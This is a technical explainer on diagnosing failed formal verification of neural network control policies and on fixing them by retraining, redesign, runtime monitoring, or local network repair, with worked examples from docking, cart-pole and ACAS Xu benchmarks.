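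The verdict alone is rarely enough to identify the cause. A counterexample may result from a fault in the policy or in the specification. A timeout or an "unknown" can have any of the four causes, because no sound verifier can certify a policy that violates the specification in even one rare case.

It makes sense to try the cheap tests first:

1. Simulate the closed loop and look for a violation.
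2. Confirm any violation with a calculation that accounts for numerical error.
3. Tighten the bounds.
4. Split the problem into smaller pieces.
5. Shrink the starting set until a proof succeeds.

### Searching for a violation

Simulations that start from the corners of the starting set can be better at finding failures than the usual random starts. According to Sasaki and colleagues, the JuliaReach team started the airplane benchmark with every uncertain variable at the top of its range, and the airplane's sideways position went past its limit within seven control steps.

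A gradient search, which moves each state towards a violation, is more directed, but it explores only the neighborhood of the states it starts from. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (Clement, Pierro and colleagues, 2026) explains that, as a result, when a training program calls the verifier each time the search finds no violation, the verifier may run for a long time before finding one that the search missed.

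CORA checks whether a simulated violation is real, despite the simulator's errors, by repeating the run as a reachability analysis from a single starting point. The computed set contains the true trajectory and is only as wide as the possible error. If the whole set lies outside the permitted region at some moment, the violation is certain. Suppose a simulated spacecraft exceeds the docking speed limit by 0.1 mm/s. An error bound of 0.02 mm/s would confirm the violation, but a bound of 0.5 mm/s would not.

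Verifiers that examine only the network can also report false violations. A solver that approximates the ReLU units may return an input that breaks the property in the approximation but not in the network. Running the network once on that input shows whether the violation is real. *Dynamic Algorithm Termination for Branch-and-Bound-based Neural Network Verification* (Kaulen, König and Hoos, 2025) studies VeriNet among other tools. If the violation is false, VeriNet searches around the input for a real one and splits the problem if it finds none.

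### Violations that no policy could avoid

A confirmed violation shows that the policy fails, but another policy might have done no better from the same start. A quick check is to calculate what the best possible actions would have achieved. The airplane in the counterexample starts with a sideways speed of 1.27 and may drift at most 1 unit. A constant deceleration of 1.27²/2, or about 0.81, would stop it within that distance. Gravity in this model is 1, so the required force is about 0.8 times the airplane's weight. The benchmark sets no limit on the forces, so a better policy could have kept the airplane within its sideways limit. For the two fastest descents in VerticalCAS, the same check shows that no policy could have met the specification, so only changing the specification would help.

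A braking example shows how early a collision can become unavoidable. Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s, can brake at 8 m/s² and makes a decision every 0.1 seconds. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 m to stop. At 26 m the policy could still prevent the collision by braking, but it keeps the speed constant, and at the next decision, at 24 m, the car can no longer stop in time. The policy brakes at 16 m, and the car hits the obstacle one second later at 12 m/s.

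The faulty decision came 15 steps before the crash. During the last ten steps the car was braking as hard as it could, so correcting the final action would not have prevented the crash. Kresse and colleagues use the term "losing set" for the states from which a violation is unavoidable. No policy can meet a specification that includes any of these states in X0.

Kresse and colleagues locate the faulty decision by working backwards from the first computed set that fails the safety check. They look for a different action there that avoids the violation. If they find none, they keep going back one step at a time, looking for an action that leaves a safe choice available at the following step. If the search reaches the start without success, their program returns "unknown". It may be that no choice of actions from the starting state is safe, but the program may also have used bounds that were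 too loose or not tried the right action.

The number of steps the search must cover depends on the system. In a cruise-control problem with large starting gaps between the cars, it had to cover at least 11. In docking, two were enough, probably because the thrusters can slow the spacecraft much faster than the speed limit tightens.

Knowing the losing set in advance makes the search much faster. For shorter starting gaps, verification and repair together took 163 seconds on average without a record of losing states. The time fell to 29 seconds when the program stored the losing states it found, and to 3 seconds when it had the exact losing set from the start.

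### Mapping the whole failing region

A single counterexample may be an isolated failure or part of a large failing region. Enumeration methods show which by computing the whole set of inputs in X for which the network gives a forbidden output. According to the survey by Marzari and colleagues, designers can use this set to collect more training data in the failing regions, build a recovery mechanism that steers the system away from them, or estimate the remaining risk.

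Exact enumeration describes the failing region as a collection of flat-sided pieces that together cover all of it and nothing else. This problem is #P-hard, meaning it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a 3-SAT problem, whereas ordinary verification only has to decide whether a failing input exists. Approximate methods such as PREMAP return pieces that provably lie inside the failing region but cover only part of it, for example 90%. Probabilistic methods also allow a small share of the returned volume to lie outside the region.

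The probabilistic method ε-ProVe, described in *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023), runs the network on sample inputs from a box to estimate the range of outputs. If that range is entirely on one side of the safety limit, the method labels the box safe or unsafe accordingly. Otherwise, it splits the box. Repeated splitting can produce thousands of tiny boxes.

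*On the Probabilistic Learnability of Compact Neural Network Preimage Bounds* (Marzari, Bicego et al., 2025) introduced RF-ProVe to get fewer, larger boxes. It labels 20,000 random inputs by running the network, then trains many shallow decision trees on them. Each tree divides the input space into boxes, and RF-ProVe keeps those that contain only failing samples. When a box has too few samples, RF-ProVe tests n new ones from it and discards the box if any of them doesn't fail.

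The number n follows from a short calculation. If less than a fraction R of a box fails, the chance that n random samples all fail is below Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to a small probability δ gives

n = ln δ / ln R

For R = 0.995 and δ = 0.001, n is about 1,380. A box in which more than 0.5% of the volume doesn't fail therefore has less than a 0.1% chance of passing. This limit applies to each box separately, so the chance that at least one such box passes grows with the number of boxes tested.

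The table compares the methods on the VerticalCAS networks and on a harder task in which an aircraft joins a formation. In both cases the goal was to cover 90% of the region where the network gives a particular output.

| Method | VerticalCAS: pieces, coverage, time | Formation task: pieces, coverage, time |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | 131, 100%, 6,352 s | Network too large |
| PREMAP | 15, 90.8%, 12.8 s | 1,002, 78.7%, 656 s |
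| ε-ProVe | 122, 90.5%, 0.65 s | 4,929, 85.0%, 260 s |
| RF-ProVe | 15, 90.5%, 0.3 s | 136, 90.1%, 66 s |

On VerticalCAS, leaving the last tenth of the region uncovered cut the running time from almost two hours to 13 seconds, and every returned piece was still provably correct. Also accepting a small error cut it to under a second. On the formation task, ε-ProVe had memory problems before it reached the target. RF-ProVe reached it with an error of 0.3%, and its 136 boxes are much easier for a designer to inspect than ε-ProVe's 4,929.

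These maps show where the network makes a particular decision, but they don't show where the closed loop will fail. Clement and colleagues accounted for the plant's dynamics by mapping violations of a certificate function's conditions, which compare each state with its successor. They kept the controller fixed and trained only the certificate function, using samples from the mapped regions. For a robot arm, reaching a verified certificate took 29 minutes on average, compared with 2.2 hours when they trained on counterexamples from a gradient search, though the times varied widely between runs. The certified region covered 70% of the states from which simulated runs stayed safe, compared with 49% using the gradient search. On cart-pole, the method was also faster, but the certified region was no larger because boxes fit the system's curved failure boundary poorly.

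### When the verdict is "unknown"

If no search finds a violation, comparing the computed sets with simulated trajectories helps to identify the cause. For docking, CORA's sets grow rapidly around stable trajectories, which suggests that its bounds are loose. Kresse and colleagues certified other policies from a region that contains the whole competition starting set, so the specification is achievable. They also simulated the competition's own policy, and every run from that region was safe. However, about 5% of the runs that began on a circle 130 m from the chief were unsafe, so the policy does fail farther out, and it could still fail in rare cases inside the starting set.

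Tightening the bounds may only require different settings. The JuliaReach team set the error tolerance of its Taylor models to 0.5 for docking but to 10⁻⁹ for the double pendulum. Checking a more precise condition can also help. Simulations of the unicycle showed that it reaches its goal region only at the last moment, so the team checked the computed set at exactly 10 seconds instead of over the whole final time interval, which gave a tighter result.

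Splitting the starting set into smaller pieces takes more computation but can succeed where a single run fails. CORA returned "unknown" for the "less robust" double pendulum, but CROWN-Reach proved the property with 225 pieces and JuliaReach with 72.

The pieces that remain undecided are also good places to look for violations, because a piece that contains a real violation will never pass, however small the verifier makes it. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses this idea to decide which branches to explore first, ranking them by how likely they are to contain a counterexample. One version sometimes picks a lower-ranked branch, in case the ranking is wrong. The order matters most when a violation exists, since a proof has to cover every branch anyway.

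### Proofs on a smaller starting set

If splitting also fails, the engineers can look for a part of the starting set on which the proof succeeds. Teams in the 2026 ARCH-COMP did this for three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tool | Reduced starting set | Share of original volume | Full set proved by another tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Docking | JuliaReach | Velocities within ±0.14 m/s instead of ±0.28 | 25% | No |
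| Quadrotor | JuliaReach | Positions and velocities within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4 | One part in 10¹² | Yes, CORA and CROWN-Reach |
| Cart-pole | CORA | All four ranges cut to 40% | 2.6% | No |

The volume shrinks quickly because the reductions multiply. Cutting four ranges to 40% of their original width leaves 0.4⁴, or 2.6%, of the volume, and cutting six ranges to a hundredth leaves 10⁻¹² of it.

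A successful proof on a smaller set doesn't show why the original run failed. The bounds may have been too loose for the larger set, or the part left out may contain a real violation, so that part is the obvious place to run more simulations. For the quadrotor, CORA's proof on the full set shows that JuliaReach failed because its bounds were too loose.

A reduced certificate limits when control can be handed to the policy. For docking, another controller would first have to slow the deputy to at most 0.14 m/s along each axis, between 70 and 106 m from the chief on both axes. The guarantee then lasts 40 seconds. It restarts whenever the deputy is back inside the certified set at a control step, but it can't be renewed once the deputy has come closer than 70 m along either axis. For cart-pole, something else would have to bring the pole to within 0.04 radians (about 2.3 degrees) of upright,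 with the cart within 4 cm of the middle and both nearly at rest. The JuliaReach proof for the quadrotor allows deviations of only 4 mm and 4 mm/s, which is too little to be useful.

If verification certifies a set that the system never leaves, a filter can also enforce that set during operation. At each step, the filter of Clement and colleagues predicts the state that the main controller's action would lead to. If that state is in the certified set, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it substitutes the action of a backup controller, which is proven to keep the system in the set as long as the model is accurate. Because the proof covers the backup controller, the main controller doesn't need its own certificate.

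Clement and colleagues tested this kind of filter on a simulated racing car with obstacles on the track. The main controller collided in all five runs without the filter and in none with it, although the filter overrode an average of 58% of the controller's actions. The docking and cart-pole proofs would not support such a filter, because they cover only 40 and 10 seconds respectively and don't show that the system stays in the starting set.

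### How long to keep refining

More computation usually brings diminishing returns. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) reports this both for tightening the bounds of one subproblem and for splitting more deeply. Its algorithm therefore tracks how much each split improves the bounds to decide when to switch to a tighter but slower method. In one test in *Bound Tightening using Rolling-Horizon Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2024), tightening with a 30-second limit settled about as many units as letting it finish, which took more than four hours for some layers.

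Kaulen and colleagues trained classifiers to predict, at regular checkpoints, whether a run would finish before its time limit. The inputs include the number of unstable units, how close a search for counterexamples came to succeeding, the current bounds and the share of branches already proved. Stopping the runs predicted to time out cut total running time by 64% on average, and the verifiers still solved about as many problems. The classifiers learn from many earlier runs on similar problems, which a team with a single controller won't have. They were also tested only on networks alone, not on closed loops. The team can still watch the same signs, since a longer run may succeed if the share of proved branches keeps rising but is unlikely to help if it has stalled.

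It is worth trying a second tool before changing the policy. CORA's result on the double pendulum might have led a designer to retrain the policy, but two other tools certified it.

A new policy can be much easier to verify. In the ARCH-COMP navigation task, a robot must avoid an obstacle and reach a goal, and the tools were tested on two policies for doing this. CORA took 412 seconds and repeated splitting to verify the one from standard training, and JuliaReach couldn't verify it at all. The other was trained using sets of states instead of single points, and the two tools verified it in 2 and 8 seconds. Saving seven minutes of computation is little reason to retrain, but the difference would matter if the first policy took days to verify or if the team expected to repeat the proof many times.

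No docking policy can widen the 7 mm/s margin at the worst starting corner, but a different kind of policy helped. Kresse and colleagues used policies that divide the state space into cells and give one fixed action in each, so the verifier doesn't have to approximate the network's output. They certified one exactly as trained, from the larger starting region all the way to docking, in about 23 minutes.

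## Retraining or redesigning a policy that failed

When the policy itself is at fault, engineers can train the same network further on the states where it failed, or they can change its design and train a new one. Retraining is easy to automate. Redesign takes human judgment, but it can remove a fault that further training would leave in place and make the next policy easier to verify.

### The retraining loop

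Automated retraining repeats five steps until the verifier returns "verified" or the engineers give up:

1. Run the verifier and collect the counterexamples it finds.
2. Create variants of each counterexample by shifting it slightly.
3. Add the counterexamples and variants to the training data, with extra weight.
4. Train again, usually from the current weights.
5. Verify the whole specification again.

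In *Scalable Synthesis and Verification of String Stable Neural Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2025) make 20 variants of each counterexample by adding random noise, which keeps the network from correcting only a single point. Giving counterexamples extra weight in training helps because ordinary samples far outnumber them. Zhou and colleagues start with 30,000 samples, so one counterexample and its variants make up only 0.07% of the data.

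A counterexample shows that an action was wrong, but not which action would have been right. Training therefore needs a score that it can improve. If the proof relies on a certificate function V, the score can be the amount by which one of the conditions fails. For the condition that V must fall by at least ε at every step, Mandal and colleagues use

max(0, V(g(x)) − V(x) + ε + δ)

The score is zero if the condition holds at x by at least δ. The next state g(x) depends on the policy's action, so the gradient of the score gives the direction in which to change the weights of both the policy and V.

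Deshmukh, Kapinski and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Neural Network Controllers for Dynamical Systems with Safety Guarantees*, instead choose a barrier function B in advance and add a steep penalty to the training loss wherever B rises when it should fall. They also judge a policy by its worst result over all the stored states rather than its average. Good results elsewhere then can't make up for a failure at an old counterexample, so earlier faults should not return if the optimizer finds weights with a low worst-case loss.

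Retraining can also make a policy worse at what it already did well, so Zhou and colleagues penalize the new policy when its actions differ from the original policy's.

The small network that drove a vehicle into a wall at x = 2 shows how the loop proceeds. Suppose training may change one weight, w, which starts at 1:

u = ReLU(x+1) − w·ReLU(x)

For positive x the speed is 1 − (w − 1)x, so a larger w slows the vehicle near the wall at x = 2. From every position below 2, the vehicle must still be below 2 half a second later. At w = 1 the verifier might return the counterexample x = 1.5, from which the vehicle reaches the wall in one half-second step. If training raises w to 1.1, the vehicle gets only to 1.925 from there, but it still hits the wall from any position beyond about 1.58. That threshold rises to about 1.76 at w = 1.3 and to 2 at w = 1.5, where no violations remain.

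### Why earlier proofs lapse

A certificate applies only to the exact weights that were verified. At w = 1 the example policy never outputs a negative speed, so a verifier could prove that the vehicle never reverses. After retraining to w = 1.55, the vehicle is now safe from the wall, but it reverses whenever x is above 1.82, which violates a requirement the policy used to satisfy.

Retraining a larger network usually changes almost all its weights, and each weight affects the output for many inputs. The verifier computed its bounds from the old weights, so it has to compute them again. In a closed loop, a small change in one action also shifts every later state. A team that has verified a policy on 70 of 71 subregions and then retrains it to fix the last one has to verify all 71 again.

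A proof remains valid only if everything it depends on stays the same. For example, retraining a certificate function without changing the policy doesn't affect proofs about the policy's individual decisions. Zhou and colleagues apply the same principle to platoons of vehicles in which each follower reacts only to the vehicle in front. Adding vehicles at the back doesn't affect how those ahead move, so the existing controllers and proofs remain valid.

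When Zhou and colleagues added five vehicles to a platoon of five, this reuse cut verification time from 236 seconds to 61. Total time fell by only 12%, because most of it was spent on training. When they added a fourth drone to a formation of three, where verification took longer than training, total time fell by about half, from 706 seconds to 360.

### Whether the loop ends

The loop is not guaranteed to end in general. In the wall example, training might raise w each time by just enough to fix the latest counterexample. The verifier could then always find another one slightly closer to the wall, and w would approach 1.5 without reaching it.

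A margin prevents this. Suppose training must keep the next position at or below 1.95, instead of just below 2, for every counterexample found so far. The next position changes by at most as much as the starting position does, so any new counterexample must lie at least 0.05 beyond the last one. All counterexamples lie between 1.5 and 2, so the loop ends after at most ten of them.

Preciado (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification*, proves a more general result for a verifier that tests a finite grid of N points. It rests on three assumptions:

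- Some choice of weights meets the requirement, with a margin, at every point that could enter the training data.
- Training always finds weights that do so at every point collected so far.
- Whenever the verifier rejects a candidate, it returns a grid point at which the candidate really fails the test.

A point already in the training data can't fail again, so each rejection adds a new grid point, and the loop ends after at most N additions. This bound is of little practical use because Preciado's main grid has about four million points and ordinary gradient training doesn't guarantee the second assumption.

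Preciado's experiments show two ways the loop can fail, though the loop in them trains a contraction metric instead of a policy. A contraction metric is a way of measuring distance under which nearby trajectories of a fixed system move closer together. The verifier tests the metric at grid points and requires a margin at each one to cover the space in between. The required margin grows with the grid spacing and with the steepness of the function being tested.

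On a coarse grid of 121 × 121 points, 19 of 20 runs stalled. Training used a smaller margin than the verifier required, so the resulting metrics met the training objective everywhere but failed verification. New counterexamples then produced no error, and the weights stopped changing. Preciado next set the training margin above the verifier's current requirement. The retrained functions became steeper, which raised the required margin again, and all 20 runs diverged.

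On a grid of 2001 × 2001 points, the same rule succeeded in 19 of 20 runs, after a median of two rounds of retraining. A fixed training margin succeeded in all 20 runs on that grid. The finer grid solved the problem, and the change in the training rule made no useful difference. If a loop has stalled, verifying the current candidate more precisely is therefore worth trying before another round of training.

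The loop also can't succeed if no policy meets the conditions. Deshmukh and colleagues describe a system with two state variables in which the control input acts only on the first, while the second grows in proportion to itself. From the point (0, 1), the system leaves the unit circle whatever the policy does, so the circle can't serve as a barrier. They avoid such cases by checking before training that, at every point on the barrier, some action would keep the system inside.

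### Redesigning the docking policy

Mandal and colleagues began with a docking policy that had two hidden layers of 256 units each. They tried to prove by k-induction that after k steps, either the deputy's distance from the chief or its speed would have fallen. Verification took a long time, and in many regions the verifier found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the deputy started almost at rest 0.74 m from the chief, just outside the docking region. The policy steered it steadily away and turned it around only after many steps.

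The researchers did not add these counterexamples to the training data. They used them to decide what to change in the design:

| | Original | Redesigned | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden layers | Two of 256 tanh units | Two of 20 ReLU units | Faster verification, with units that most verifiers support |
| Inputs | Position, velocity, speed and current speed limit | Position and velocity | Fewer irregular trajectories |
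| Distance used in the reward | Straight-line distance | \|x\| + \|y\| | Match the property to be proved |
| Starting distance in training | Up to 150 m | Up to 5 m | An easier task to learn |
| Docking radius in training | 0.5 m | 0.25 m | Better control close to the chief |

The smaller layers reduce the number of weights and biases from about 68,000 to about 600. Dropping the two extra inputs, speed and distance, removes square roots from the closed loop, because each is the square root of a sum of squares.

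The new distance reward is the change, from one step to the next, in

f(d) = 2·2^(−d/5) + 2·2^(−d/0.5)

where d is |x| + |y| in metres. The first term halves every 5 m and rewards progress from farther out. The second halves every half metre and matters only near the chief. Moving from 5 m to 4.5 m earns 0.07, while moving from 1 m to 0.5 m earns 0.62. Every step away from the chief costs reward immediately, which discourages detours like the one in the counterexample.

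Mandal and colleagues then verified the new policy for positions within 25 m of the chief and velocities of up to 0.2 m/s, both measured along each axis. They divided the positions into 25 squares and split a region further whenever the verifier timed out, which left 71 subregions. All of them passed, with k between 1 and 12. Verification took just under four hours in total, an average of 194 seconds per subregion. Half the subregions took less than two seconds, and the longest took 4,296. The regions nearest the chief were the hardest to verify. Under the new policy, the spacecraft flew almost straight to the docking region from the starting state of the earlier counterexample.

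The researchers give much of the credit to the new reward. But they changed everything at once, so the result doesn't show how much each change contributed or whether the large network would have passed with the new reward alone.

They had first tried a different redesign, in polar coordinates. Distance is then a single state variable, so the property no longer needs |x| + |y| as a substitute. Training a policy with polar inputs took some adjustment but worked. However, the equations of motion, which the verifier also has to handle, became highly nonlinear in these coordinates, and the piecewise-linear approximations their tool produced were too complex to verify.

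### How the docking claim narrowed

The original task was to dock from up to 150 m away while obeying the speed limit. The k-induction proof doesn't show that the deputy obeys the speed limit or that it ever docks.

Even the weaker conclusion, that the deputy must at some point move closer, relies on the unproven assumption that the deputy stays within the 25 m and 0.2 m/s bounds. The argument applies the property repeatedly along the trajectory, but the verifier proved it only within those bounds. The property also can't hold when the deputy is at rest at the chief's position, because neither distance nor speed can decrease further, so the verified region presumably excludes the docking region.

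The shorter starting distance in training, by contrast, does not limit the proof. A verifier can examine states that never occurred in training, and here the corners of the verified region are 35 m from the chief, seven times as far as the farthest training start. The proof shows that the policy still satisfies this property at those distances. It does not cover the ARCH-COMP starting distances of 70 to 106 m along each axis. Mandal and colleagues were still working on larger starting distances when they published.

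Replacing the docking circle with a smaller square was harmless because a proof for the square implies the original claim. But "the distance or the speed falls" does not imply "the deputy docks". A team that changes a specification between rounds therefore has to check that the new version implies the old one, or it may validly prove something other than what it set out to show.

### A certificate for the whole docking task

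The same group obtained a stronger result by training a policy together with a reach-while-avoid function V, which covers both arrival and the speed limit. Other approaches had failed. When they computed reachable sets forwards, they found no sequence of sets that ended inside the docking region. They also divided the states into cells and mapped which cells the deputy could move between. The map contained loops, so they could not rule out that the deputy would circle forever, and using smaller cells only produced longer loops.

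In the certificate approach, Mandal and colleagues first train V alone for a few iterations, because a V with random weights would push the policy in arbitrary directions. They then train both networks, divide the state space into equal pieces and verify the conditions on each. They add any counterexamples to the data with extra weight and repeat the process until the verifier finds none.

*Formally Verifying Deep Reinforcement Learning Controllers with Lyapunov Barrier Certificates* adds two design changes that make V easier to train and verify. The first is a filter around the network that sets V to a fixed low value for states in the goal region and a fixed high value for unsafe states. The network computes V only for the remaining states.

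The condition on unsafe states then holds automatically, so training can ignore it and the verifier has fewer queries to run. The low value in the goal region makes it easier to meet the condition that V must fall at every step. With random initial weights, V could be high in the goal region, and it would then rise as a deputy came in to dock.

The second change is to train a series of certificate functions separately and verify them jointly, which covers a larger set of states than one small network could. Keeping each network small matters because the verifier has to analyze the policy and V together.

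Mandal and colleagues used these methods to prove that a docking policy reaches the goal region and never breaks the speed limit on the way, which they describe as their most complete verification result. The proof applies only to this policy, which was trained for the purpose, so it doesn't certify the original 256-unit policy or the one that passed k-induction.

### How many rounds retraining takes

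Published figures for retraining are hard to compare, partly because the retraining loops change different components. Deshmukh and colleagues retrained the policy and kept the barrier function fixed. Zhou and colleagues, who aimed for string stability, retrained the policies and certificate functions together. String stability means that a disturbance, such as one car braking, doesn't grow as it passes along a chain of vehicles or other connected units. Clement and colleagues retrained the certificate function and kept the policy fixed. In the table, a round is one cycle of verification and retraining, but the figures for Clement and colleagues are average numbers of calls to the verifier.

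| Source | System | Retrained | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Car following a path, 2 state variables | Policy | 2 to 4 | Verified |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Bicycle and an academic example, 3 state variables | Policy | 35 to 47 | Verified |
| Deshmukh and colleagues | Cart-pole, 4 state variables | Policy | – | Not verified |
| Zhou and colleagues | Vehicle platoon, drone formation, microgrid | Both | 2, 3 and 6 | Verified |
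| Clement and colleagues | Pendulum, 2 state variables | Certificate function | 1 call | Verified |
| Clement and colleagues | Robot arm, 6 state variables | Certificate function | 7 calls | Verified |
| Preciado | Polynomial system, 3 state variables | Contraction metric (no policy) | 2 (median) | 11 of 20 runs verified |

When Deshmukh and colleagues went from two state variables to three, they needed about ten times as many rounds, even though their largest network had only 161 weights and biases. They attribute the failure on cart-pole to the solver, dReal, not to the training. Tools developed since their 2020 method have verified cart-pole controllers.

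The number of rounds is a poor predictor of computing time. The 35 rounds for the bicycle took less than 15 minutes in total. Zhou and colleagues' method needed about as long for training and verification on a microgrid with ten inverters.

The retrained platoon controllers also performed better in simulation. When the lead vehicle's speed varied by 7 m/s in a slow cycle, the original policy amplified the variation by a factor of up to 4.6 from one vehicle to the next. With the retrained policy, the factor stayed just below 1.

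In Preciado's three-variable test, the other nine runs were inconclusive. In each, the verifier reached its limit of 12,000 boxes, and retraining then did not change the weights because the training error was already zero. The metrics from these runs may well be valid. On a power-grid model, rechecking metrics without retraining, using eight times as many boxes, certified two that the smaller limit had left undecided.

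### Whether counterexamples are worth collecting

Counterexamples take effort to find, so they should produce better results than the same amount of ordinary data. Clement and colleagues tested this by replacing their enumeration of failing regions with uniform random sampling and keeping only the samples that violated a condition. On the pendulum, training took 1,563 iterations with enumeration and 1,934 with random sampling. An iteration is one pass through the training procedure, usually without a call to the verifier, so it is not the same as a round. The pendulum result is weak evidence, because the random-sampling figure varied by about 500 iterations between runs.

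The evidence is much stronger for the robot arm, where enumeration led to a verified certificate after 2,129 iterations on average, while random sampling had not produced one after 5,000. The arm has six state variables, so random samples probably land in the remaining failing regions too rarely for training to correct them.

Preciado found no such benefit on the power-grid model. All 20 runs trained with counterexamples were certified on the smallest region and none on the two larger ones, and training on a fixed set of random points gave the same counts. The model has only two state variables, so 512 random points cover its state space well. Counterexamples are most useful where failures are rare and ordinary sampling misses them.

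The best network size can also be larger than the docking redesign suggests. When Clement and colleagues widened the pendulum's certificate network from 32 to 64 units per layer, iterations fell from 1,563 to 496. A larger network makes each verification harder but gives training more freedom to satisfy the conditions. Shrinking a network therefore helps only until the network is too small to represent a function that would pass verification.

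### Training several candidates and choosing one

Engineers can also train several policies from different random weights, verify each one and keep one that passes. The training runs are independent, so they can run in parallel. A quick search for counterexamples can discard bad candidates before the team spends hours on full proofs of the others.

Preciado's results suggest when choosing among candidates would work, although they concern contraction metrics. If 11 of 20 runs succeed, the chance that all new runs fail is about 9% for three runs and 2% for five. On the larger power-grid regions, none of the 20 runs succeeded at first, so a few more would probably not have helped. Choosing among candidates works when success depends on luck in training, but not when the obstacle is the specification, the network design or the verifier.

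Choosing among trained policies is safer with a sound verifier than with simulation alone. Suppose a team trains 100 policies and each fails from 0.3% of starting states. Each has about a 5% chance of passing 1,000 simulated runs from random starting states, so about five will probably pass, and the team might deploy one, believing it is safe. A sound verifier would certify none of them, no matter how many such policies the team trained.

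### Retraining when the plant model is unknown

A verifier needs equations for the system being controlled. A team that can run the system but has no equations for it can still collect failures during operation. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, use a runtime monitor, a program that observes the states during each run and flags violations. They then retrain the networks on the flagged states.

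A monitor that checks only for unsafe states reports a collision after it has happened, possibly many steps after the faulty decision. Yu and colleagues' monitor also checks the conditions of a barrier function, and these can be violated well before the collision. One condition limits how fast the barrier value may move towards the unsafe side. Without equations for the system's dynamics, the monitor estimates this rate from the difference between two successive observations.

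They tested the method on a simulated delivery drone that had to avoid 1,024 others. After 1,000 monitored runs, they retrained both the policy and the barrier function:

| Monitor | States flagged | Time spent in safe states after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| None (original policy) | – | 93.99% |
| Unsafe states only | 878 | 96.61% |
| Unsafe states and barrier conditions | 548 | 99.13% |
| Predicted violations | 146 | 99.06% |

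The last monitor estimates how soon the system could reach a violation, given a limit on its acceleration, and flags states using thresholds the user sets. With the thresholds used here, it flagged a sixth as many states as the simple monitor and still led to a safer policy.

In a second test, a ship among 32 others already had a policy that was almost always safe, but its barrier function often violated the conditions. Yu and colleagues kept the policy and retrained only the barrier function, which greatly reduced the violations.

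Neither result certifies that the policy is safe. The drone still spent nearly 1% of its time in unsafe states. Its barrier function met the condition on the rate of change only about 91% of the time, so it doesn't prove safety even for the observed runs. Yu and colleagues note that retraining could make a policy worse, though they never saw this happen. They recommend the method for policies that are already safe at least 90% of the time.

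A team that wants a proof can first fit a model to data, as Zhou and colleagues do. They train a network to imitate the plant, measure its largest error on a grid of sample states, and add an allowance for the states in between. The certificate function must then fall by an extra margin that covers this total error. The allowance depends on how quickly the true plant's response can change between states. Zhou and colleagues assume a limit on this rate is known from physics, because no finite set of samples can establish it.

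## Repairing only the part of a policy that fails

Retraining a policy to fix one failure can spoil behavior that was already correct. Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues (2025), in *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation*, measured this damage on the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must back up one hill to gain enough momentum to climb the other. They divided the starting states into 900 regions, and a verifier proved that the original policy reached the goal from every state in 366 of them. They then fine-tuned the policy with two kinds of imitation learning. The verifier could no longer prove this for 89% of the 366 regions after one kind and 91% after the other.

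The imitation methods had few examples to learn from, because the planning program that supplied them succeeded from only 2 of 8,173 failing starts. But a reinforcement learning method that gathered its own experience also lost 89% of the proofs. The car may still reach the goal from those regions, but there is no longer a proof that it will. The losses also depend on the task, since neither imitation method lost any proofs on a simulated underwater vehicle.

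Repair methods try to avoid this damage by changing the policy only where it fails.

### Patching a network by itself

The first methods dealt with networks alone. They take a region of inputs that produce forbidden outputs and change the network so that its outputs there become acceptable. Even one weight can influence the output for every input, so changing only a few weights doesn't keep the effect local.

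Fu and Li (2021), in *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees*, therefore leave the original network as it is and add the output of a second, small network to it. Their method, REASSURE, builds this patch from ramps of the form

r(x) = ReLU(γx + 1) − ReLU(γx)

The ramp is 0 for x below −1/γ and 1 for x above 0. With γ = 1 it is the small example network from earlier sections, and a larger γ makes it steeper. Two ramps mark out a range from a to b:

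s(x) = ReLU(r(x − a) + r(b − x) − 1)

This is 1 inside the range and 0 everywhere more than 1/γ outside it. A region with more sides needs one ramp per side. If p is the correction that the failing region needs, and K is at least as large as |p| anywhere, the patch is

ReLU(p + K·s − K) − ReLU(−p + K·s − K)

It equals p where s = 1 and zero where s = 0.

REASSURE repairs a network one linear region at a time. A linear region is a set of inputs over which no ReLU unit switches on or off. Fu and Li's example is y = ReLU(x₁ + 2x₂ − 1) + ReLU(2x₁ − x₂), with inputs between 0 and 1 and a required output between 0 and 2. Where both units are active, y = 3x₁ + x₂ − 1, which exceeds the limit by reaching 3 at (1, 1). Adding p = 0.5 − 0.5x₁ − x₂ changes the output to 2.5x₁ − 0.5, which stays between 0 and 2 because x₁ lies between 0.2 and 1 in that region. The correction printed in the paper, −(x₁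 + x₂)/2, also keeps the output from exceeding 2, but it lowers the output at (0.2, 0.4) to −0.3, below the required minimum of 0.

Fu and Li proved that with steep enough ramps, no region that met the requirement stops meeting it. They tested REASSURE on a simplified version of ACAS Xu with three inputs, whose network failed in 87 linear regions to advise "strong right" for a nearby intruder approaching from the left. REASSURE fixed all 87 regions in 2.5 seconds, and the network's overall accuracy fell from 97.9% to 97.8%.

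An earlier method, from *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks* (2021), also fixed all 87, but accuracy fell to 85.6%. The method uses the original weights to decide which units are active and a second set to compute their values. Changes to one layer of the second set affect the output linearly, so a linear program can find the changes needed. The fix is provable, but the new weights act on every input. When Fu and Li used this method to repair 20 or 50 of the regions, it broke 8% of the correct regions they checked for an intruder approaching from the right.

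Such side effects are common. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) compared 16 methods, including REASSURE, and counted inputs that a network classified correctly before the fix and wrongly after it. No method fixed errors best while also improving accuracy and preserving the network's other properties. The study tested the predictions of networks on their own, not networks used for control.

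### Why a closed loop is harder to repair

A method such as REASSURE requires the inputs that fail and the correct outputs for them. A failed closed-loop analysis supplies neither, because it shows an unsafe state but not the decision that caused it. In the earlier braking example, that decision came 15 steps before the crash.

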